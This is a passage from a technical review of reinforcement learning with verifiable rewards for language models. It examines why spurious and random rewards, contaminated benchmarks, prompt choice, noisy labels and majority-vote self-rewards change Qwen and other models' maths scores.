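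Also, a problem labeled "unsolvable" may be one that the untrained model solves very rarely. Suppose a model's only errors come from passing results between functions, and training raises its success rate at each pass from 10% to 70%. On problems with two functions, which need one pass, accuracy rises by the same amount. Problems with five functions need four passes, so accuracy rises from $0.1^4=0.01\%$ to $0.7^4=24\%$. Even with 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would solve such a problem only about 10% of the time. The same change therefore looks like reweighting of an old skill on short problems and like a new ability on long ones. The string results fit this pattern, since extra attempts closed the gap between the models at Levels 1 and 2 and widened it at the deeper levels.

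The grammar experiment offers a stricter test, because a shortcut there is new in the sense that no training example contained it. But the shortcut's usefulness depends on the 256-token limit. With more space, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time, though not very reliably, since even with 1,024 attempts it solved only 62.5% of the problems that do fit within the limit. The trained model gained a quicker way to do something that was already possible in principle. Mathematicians gain something similar when they prove a lemma and then cite it instead of repeating its proof, and most people would say they had learned something new.

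If a new ability must instead include a component the model never had, these experiments give no clear example of a correctness reward producing one. The shortcuts consisted of known rules, the string model already knew every function, and the model solved the Manufactoria puzzles it had previously failed only after receiving partial credit or practicing on related puzzles.

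## Does the reward have to be right?

All five explanations assume a reward that goes to right answers more often than to wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on spurious rewards, which have no useful relation to correctness. One family of models improved almost as much as it did with an answer key. Other researchers have since traced the result to the training algorithm, leaked test problems, low starting scores and mislabelled data.

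### Gains from coin flips and wrong answers

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a large set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | MATH-500 after training | Gain in points | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | its answer is right | 78.5% | 29.1 | 15.3 |
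| Wrong labels | its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin flip | a random draw favours it, half of the time | 70.8% | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | it has a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 63.2% | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Shao and colleagues made the wrong labels by taking the model's most common answer to each problem and keeping only the problems where that answer was wrong. A response earned a reward only if it gave that wrong answer. On these problems the reward has a negative $J$, so the theory of random errors predicts that the model will get worse, but it improved a lot on the test problems. They suggest two reasons for this. A wrong answer often comes from mostly correct reasoning. A response also can't match any label without a readable final answer, so the reward partly works as a format reward.

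The format reward did worst on MATH-500, possibly because its updates stop once every response has a boxed answer. Rewards assigned by coin flip keep producing updates throughout training.

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. At 0.1%, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a reward, so in a step with 64 problems only about one group has any effect. The gains were still 15 to 20 points, although the speed of improvement varied. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

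Other models mostly did not benefit from spurious rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with wrong labels and format rewards, but not reliably with coin flips. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for right answers. Spurious rewards made the Llama models worse or had little effect on them. Smaller models tended to gain less from coin flips than larger ones.

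The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B look different on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than any of the models. Correctness rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, a gain of little more than one problem at most on the thirty-problem exam.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that spurious rewards might be strengthening, and found one in how Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses Python. When asked for the distance between two points, the model writes a short program, then writes "output: 10.816653826391969", and concludes that the answer is $3\sqrt{13}$. It cannot run the program, so it generates the output itself. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

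In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, made-up program output ruined accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math is much better at it, presumably because its pretraining data included many worked solutions with code. Most other models don't have this skill:

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | MATH-500 score | Score when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
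| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

For the last column, Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." If a model chose code mostly for easier problems, code would look more effective than it is. The forced opening removes that choice, and it raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models by at least 15 points, so code also helped with problems that they would otherwise have answered in words.

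Every spurious reward made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more code. With wrong labels and format rewards, the share of responses with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With coin-flip rewards, it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which performs worse with code, used less of it when trained on wrong labels, and 94% of its average gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words. The selection explanation predicts these shifts when correct answers are rewarded, but these rewards were not for correctness.

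Code explains only part of the gain. With rewards assigned by coin flip, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that used code rose from 65% to 95.6%, and its score rose to 70.8%. If its accuracy with code and its accuracy without code had both stayed the same, the shift to code would have raised the score to only about 59%, just under half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with rewards that went only to responses without Python. The format reward then no longer raised its score. The wrong labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500, but a smaller one on harder tests, so something besides code use was improving too. The model may also have learned to repeat itself less, since Qwen2.5-Math tends to get stuck in repetition. Rewarding any response that did not repeat the same text more than ten times also raised its scores, but did little for other models.

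With correctness rewards, however, the share of responses containing code rose quickly and then fell, while the accuracy of responses written only in words kept improving. Correctness rewards also still worked when Shao and colleagues disallowed Python, so the model was learning more from right answers than a preference for code.

### Why a coin flip should teach nothing

The effect of coin-flip rewards is much harder to explain than that of wrong labels or format rewards, because coin flips don't depend on the response. If the model is often right, most of the rewarded responses will be right, but this doesn't explain the effect because GRPO also penalises the unrewarded ones. Suppose that six of eight responses are right and the coin rewards four. On average, three of the four rewarded responses are right, and so are three of the four unrewarded ones. The rewarded responses get an advantage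 of +1 and the unrewarded ones get −1, so their effects cancel on average.

More generally, the advantage is independent of the response, so the average contribution of a response to the update splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)\big]=0$$

The first factor is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero and every response has the same chance of getting each value. Each update still moves the policy in a random direction, but these changes average out to zero.

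Clipping can break this symmetry. Recall that $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\varepsilon$, a positive advantage stops pushing the token up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below $1-\varepsilon$, a negative advantage stops pushing it down, but a positive one still pushes it up. Averaged over coin flips, the push on the token is

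$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, which comes to about 0.5 here. Tokens that stray outside the permitted range therefore tend to return to it.

Because the range is relative, this pull affects unlikely tokens most. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can rise freely because it can never reach its ceiling of 1.02, while one that starts at 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024. Over many updates, the policy should move towards whatever it already tends to write, much as in sharpening. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to write code, which happens to work well, whereas Llama has no comparable habit to amplify.

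Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the objective, or changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch of responses produced a single update. In the first update on a batch, $\rho$ is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. With clipping, coin-flip rewards increased the use of code and raised accuracy by about 21 points. Without it, there was no consistent gain, though some of the runs that deleted the clipping term reached high accuracy by chance. The single-update runs were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift. In June 2025 the researchers left the exact mechanism open, but by their February 2026 revision they presented clipping as the explanation.

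### Tests of the clipping explanation

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL don't use clipping and closely follow the true gradient, which is zero for random rewards. Both left the model's accuracy flat when the rewards were random and raised it when the rewards were for right answers. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

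They also tested a problem without language, in which a policy chose repeatedly between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but that leaves the average advantage under random rewards at zero, so clipping is the more likely cause of the drift. The seed that made the model worse suggests that chance also has a large effect in a real run.

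In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is too rare and too weak to matter. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards and nearly the same settings, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker than it looks, because it compares typical sizes. Under coin flips the larger part averages out to zero, while the smaller part can keep pointing in the same direction. Random pushes grow only with the square root of their number, so a consistent push 17 times smaller would overtake them after about $17^2\approx 290$ updates. With eight updates per batch, a run of 300 steps has about 2,400. (The figure of 17 is a minimum, so clipping could still be too weak.)

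Their experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. In repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, roughly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had found. Clipping made the policy's choices less varied, as the theory predicts, and removing it made them more varied, but accuracy could improve in either case. The two groups used different training software and prompts, and each did only a few runs. With results this variable, neither group has shown that clipping is either necessary for the gain or irrelevant to it.

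Chen and colleagues also found gains outside Qwen2.5-Math. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, with coin-flip rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its updates grew out of control and its accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, it improved without the collapse. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, also improved when they trained it on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve on those harder problems, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the 7B model's gains even on the easier set.

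They conclude that strong models benefit from random rewards because coin flips do them less damage. For a group of $G$ responses with $n$ right, they define the damage as the advantage that the right responses lose on average, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, $n(G-n)/G$ is 4 if half of the responses are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. But this is also the total advantage that a perfect reward would give to the right responses, so coin flips remove all of that advantage, however strong the model is. The formula explains why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it would rise.

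The distilled Llama model's score may have risen simply because its responses became shorter. The model had learned to write long chains of thought, and Chen and colleagues limited its responses to 8,192 tokens. If it often reached that limit before finishing, shorter responses could raise its score without any improvement in its mathematics. Chen and colleagues do not say how many responses hit the limit, so this is only a possibility, but it would also explain why a model that was already good at reasoning had so much room to improve.

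### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen improves because its pretraining data included the test problems. The MATH-500 problems have been on the web for years, often with solutions. If they were in the pretraining data, later training might only have to bring out memorised answers.

To test for this contamination, they gave each model the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

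| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can't work out the missing 40% of a problem by reasoning, so this is very strong evidence of contamination. Contamination also fits the pattern of gains from spurious rewards, which were large on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME and small on the 2025 AIME.

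Wu and colleagues then built a clean test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, such as chains of five or ten operations on fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 more. The exact answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets right, so they used a reward between 0 and 1 based on how close the answer came, rather than marking it right or wrong. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better in a single attempt than it had in the best of 16 attempts before training. Rewards assigned by coin flip gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and even smaller ones on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, with 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, quickly ruined the model's performance.

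The experiment rules out the idea that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any reward improves it, but it doesn't show that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorised answers. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being uncontaminated, and better habits might help less with arithmetic. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems are changed, which memorised answers can't explain. When they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It may therefore have memorised ways of solving familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers.

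### A search for memorised answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) looked for the memorised answers in the network itself. It compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the training raised the probability the model assigned to the right answers but lowered the probability it assigned to the text as a whole. For Llama, both probabilities fell.

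To find where the change happened, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer, and that later layers adapt to it. Putting the original weights back into the feed-forward parts of those three layers lowered the trained model's accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. The same change made no difference to accuracy on the questions from LiveMathBench, which is too recent to have leaked.

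The weak point is how they identified leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but any kind of improvement would meet that definition. The original model also scored 78% on the leaked questions in this experiment, so it could already answer most of them. They treated Minerva Math as contaminated too, and found the same drop when they restored the layers (from 88% to 72%). But Wu and colleagues had found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised Minerva Math. The layers may therefore matter for some general change in how the model answers, and not specifically for recall.

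In a later, more careful test in the same study, Yan and colleagues trained a probe to find signs of leakage and weakened the suspect neurons only when it detected any. Among 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, the probe fired on 79, and the model then got 19 wrong. The probe never fired on the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench. This is reasonable evidence that some of the gain depends on familiarity with the test. But the model still answered 109 of the 128 questions correctly, so this kind of recall explains at most a minority of the new successes, unless the answers are also stored elsewhere in the network.

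### Low starting scores

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and the study of training on one example. In most of them, the starting scores were well below those published by Qwen's developers or obtained in standardised evaluations of the same models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original does when properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction would produce much of the same improvement without training.

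The appendix of *Spurious Rewards* contains some of the best evidence for this. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any training:

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| A prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
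| A prompt from another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Adding a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" to the prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points, two-thirds of the gain from training on right answers and nearly as much as the gain from training with random rewards. Other meaningless prompts did not always help, so this result was partly luck. Better formatting doesn't fully explain the gain, because the prompt that produced the most readable answers did not produce the most accurate ones.

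Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The base model had never trained with the template and did much better without it. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it could already get without the template.

The gain from each reward depends on the starting score. Measured from 68.8%, coin-flip rewards add 2 points and correctness rewards add 9.7. That comparison is slightly biased against training, because the 68.8% came from the best of several prompts while the training runs used the worst. However, runs from three of the prompts ended at about the same accuracy, so a better starting prompt mostly just reduces the gain.

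### Wrong labels that were right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang checked by hand 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

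They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem in the set, and used a rule-based checker and a second language model to remove any label that matched one. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 that were almost certainly wrong. Some of the removed labels may also have been wrong, since GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes, but the purpose was only to keep right answers out.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model trained on format rewards. In the original experiment, wrong labels had beaten the format reward by about 10 points and trailed correct labels by only 5. Correct labels in the original data probably account for part of this difference, but Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high,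 so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The wrong labels were easy to learn because they were answers the model already tended to give. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with right answers. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each test problem, the trained model's solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Rewarding a model for its common mistakes thus seems to improve how it presents answers but reduce the range of answers it tries.

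Zhu and Kang also tested random reference answers, assigning each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 and rewarding any response that gave that number. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped the training early. Unlike a coin flip, which favors no answer, a random reference answer rewards the same wrong number every time the problem comes up. If the true answer is a fraction or a formula, a correct response can never receive a reward. The model may therefore have learned to give whole numbers whatever the question, and the high learning rate could have made the drop in accuracy worse.

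Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes, using BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in the database language SQL. They checked a random sample of 600 training tasks by hand and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected tasks. On a test set that other people had already corrected, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected tasks than on the originals. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap.

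For anyone deciding whether to pay for good labels, this result is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiments because the errors were natural, the models were large, and all five did better with correct labels. The errors are also systematic, since an ambiguous question tends to mislead people and models in the same way, and systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

### How far the results reach

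Training with random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 20 points under its default prompt. The gain comes largely from the model doing more of what it could already do, such as finishing its solutions and reasoning in code, and a better prompt can have much the same effect. Researchers still disagree about how random rewards produce this change. Clipping can push the model towards its existing behaviors, but different groups have reported opposite results from removing it, and chance clearly affects individual runs.

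Similar gains from spurious rewards have not appeared on tasks where old habits and memorised problems are little help. Correctness rewards did clearly better than spurious ones on the 2025 AIME, and on random arithmetic only an accurate reward produced steady improvement. An incorrect reward can therefore bring out what a model can already do, but taking the model much further seems to require a reward that is right or nearly so.

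A large gain on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that a new reward has taught a Qwen model anything. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (ICML 2026) recommends testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. A method that does no better than random rewards has probably only brought out behavior the model already had. In the paper's tests on families other than Qwen, the one-example method often produced no gain.

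Few researchers have followed this advice, and the debate over spurious rewards is mostly about Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oertell and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Zhu and Kang all used it for their main experiments in mathematics. Much of the evidence for the other explanations also comes from Qwen models on MATH-500, including Karan and Du's tests of sharpening and the runs by Lv and colleagues in which 40% of the questions had flipped rewards. Switching to a newer Qwen model does not solve the problem, because the Wu and Yan groups both found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. Experiments with invented tasks, such as the string functions and the made-up grammar, are safer from contamination.

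## Is an answer key needed?

An answer key supplies information that the model may not have. Researchers can measure how much this information matters by removing the key and rewarding the model for giving its own most common answer, or for being confident. If this worked as well as training on true answers, most of RLVR's gain would have to come from what the base model could already do, and the accuracy of the reward would explain little. Self-generated rewards are a harder test of whether the key is needed than random rewards are, because a model's most common answer is right more often than one picked at random from its answers, at least on problems it can solve.

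### Rewards from votes and from confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test problems themselves but without their answers. For each problem:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
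4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the responses.

The model votes again whenever the problem comes up, so the labels change as the policy changes.

A confidence reward needs no votes, only the probabilities that the model computed while writing. One version is the average log probability of the response's $T$ tokens:

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})$$

If every token in one response had probability 0.9 and every token in another had 0.7, the rewards would be −0.11 and −0.36. The first response would get a positive advantage and the second a negative one, regardless of which was right. Other versions of the reward multiply the token probabilities together, or measure how far the model's predictions at each position are from uniform guessing.

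### Results on small test sets

Majority-vote training produced large gains for Zuo and colleagues. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 60.5% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |
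| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

Unlike most spurious rewards, votes also helped models outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well on MATH-500 when trained on votes as when trained on the same problems with the true answers. Training on one test set also raised its scores on the others, so the model had not just memorised its own votes.

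The trained models could also become more accurate than the majority votes they started with. After training on a set of AMC competition problems, a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model had an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its original majority answers. This is possible because an improvement on one problem can carry over to others and correct the majority answers used as their labels.

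But Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen many of these problems in pretraining, and its starting scores were low. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. On the easiest level, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and this model often gets stuck repeating itself, so much of the gain on easy problems may have come from learning to finish its responses.

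### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. The gap arises because wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem whose answer is 204:

| Answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
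| 204 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twelve different wrong answers | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but 12 of the 16 rewards are right, because a wrong answer that doesn't match the wrong label still correctly gets 0. When the label is right, all 16 rewards are right. In Zuo and colleagues' run, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers on average. For 92% of all rewards to be right, about 87% of the rewards on problems with wrong labels must have been right.

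Zuo and colleagues see this high reward accuracy as a main reason why the method works, but accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a reward is. For a model with 12.9% accuracy, a checker that gave 0 to everything would also be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. The mistakes also fall on the responses that matter most. In the example, each response with the wrong answer 113 gets an advantage of +2.08, while the right response gets −0.48 instead of the +3.87 an answer key would have given it. The vote accepts none of the right responses and a fifth of the wrong ones, so its $J$ on this problem is −0.2.

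Label accuracy is more informative. Voting gave the right label for 37% of problems, nearly three times the model's accuracy on a single attempt, and every reward on those problems was correct. On the rest, the scatter of wrong answers probably limits the damage, because a wrong answer that wins with three votes out of 16 may lose the next vote to a different wrong answer.

### Why self-rewarding sharpens the model

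In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this kind of training leads. Their argument applies the ideal formula for reweighting to the majority answer. If that answer has probability $p$, a full round of training changes it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right answer at 30% and various others share the rest, with $\beta=1$:

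| Rounds of training | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

If the most common answer had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. He et al. argue that confidence rewards lead to similar sharpening, and that this, as with the power distribution, helps only where more likely responses are more often right.

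To check this on real problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Collapse in longer training

He and colleagues then trained the same model on DAPO's set of about 17,000 problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers on three competition tests. Later, the model's answers agreed with one another more and more while their accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. They also describe another group's experiment, in which the accuracy of the model's responses fell from 44.0% to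 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five self-generated rewards, and the models eventually got worse under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on correctness rewards for 10,400 steps, though R1-Zero is a far larger model.

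Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Multiplying token probabilities penalises length, so the model's answers became too brief, as they had when Talwar and colleagues sharpened a Qwen base model. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but favours repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and with the reward based on distance from uniform guessing.

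Models also differed in how quickly they collapsed. Under majority voting, the share of correct rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B was near zero by step 200, meaning that nearly every response was wrong and still earned a reward. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The share stayed above 0.8 throughout for a small Qwen model that had learned from R1's solutions, so He and colleagues have not shown that every model must collapse. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training on true answers. This fits the selection explanation, since good habits from pretraining should help with both kinds of reward.

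Collapse also depended on the size of the training set. Over 600 steps, sets of 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. This helps explain the success of test-time training on the AIME, which has only thirty problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. A simpler explanation may be that, under GRPO, all the advantages are zero and training stops once the responses to each of the 32 problems agree with one another.

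In one experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was right, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. The model learned nothing true about those problems from the labels, so the gain must have come from some general change in how it answers, as with Shao and colleagues' wrong labels.

### Problems lost during training

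An average can rise while a model gets worse at many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems got substantially worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, although average accuracy held steady or rose. Most of the losses came from the weakest model. On MATH-500:

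| Model | Got worse | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The comparison is lopsided because the two categories have different thresholds. A problem counted as worse if its accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points. It counted as learned only if its accuracy started below 15% and reached at least 50%, so a rise from 20% to 90% did not count.

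The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on the problems where the model got worse, and that no other sizeable group of problems improved. Overall accuracy should then have fallen by more than 30 points, but they report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of training. A loss of accuracy is plausible for a weak model, since *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) also found that models with poor reasoning can end up worse than they began, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

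Lin and colleagues also found that, among the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the winning answer never changes, in which case an early lead for the right answer would only have grown. The reversals therefore suggest that updates on other problems, or chance in the sampling, can overturn a correct majority.

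### What a little outside checking restores

Taking more votes reduces errors due to chance, but it can't show whether the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that one kind of label error cannot generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision. Several groups have tested how much supervision is enough.

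*JURY-RL* (2026) keeps the vote but tries to prove the winning answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer earn the reward. Otherwise, the method discards the majority answer and uses a substitute reward that averages zero. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40% over nine tests with this method, compared with 35.56% with true answers. About 15% of the answers the check accepts are wrong, but its errors don't depend on how often the model gives an answer.

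A check that is often wrong can still improve training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to give some responses more weight in the vote. Only 25–39% of the responses the tool approved were right, according to Gupta and Joshi, yet training with the weighted vote worked better than training with a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every response the tool rejected made results worse.

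Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead obtained true answers for a fifth of the problems. They first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. When they removed only the problems with wrong majority labels, training stayed stable. Identifying those problems requires the full answer key, so they trained small classifiers to predict which labels were wrong and which corrections would change the update most. The method gets true answers for the problems selected this way, keeps the majority labels that look most reliable and drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

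| Model | Before | Votes only | True answers for a random 20% | True answers for a chosen 20% | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Choosing which problems to label recovered 85–95% of the gain from a full answer key. Labeling a random fifth of the problems did no better than using majority votes alone, because wrong majority labels on the other 80% still caused a collapse. Training on only the random fifth worked better than also including the majority-labeled problems.

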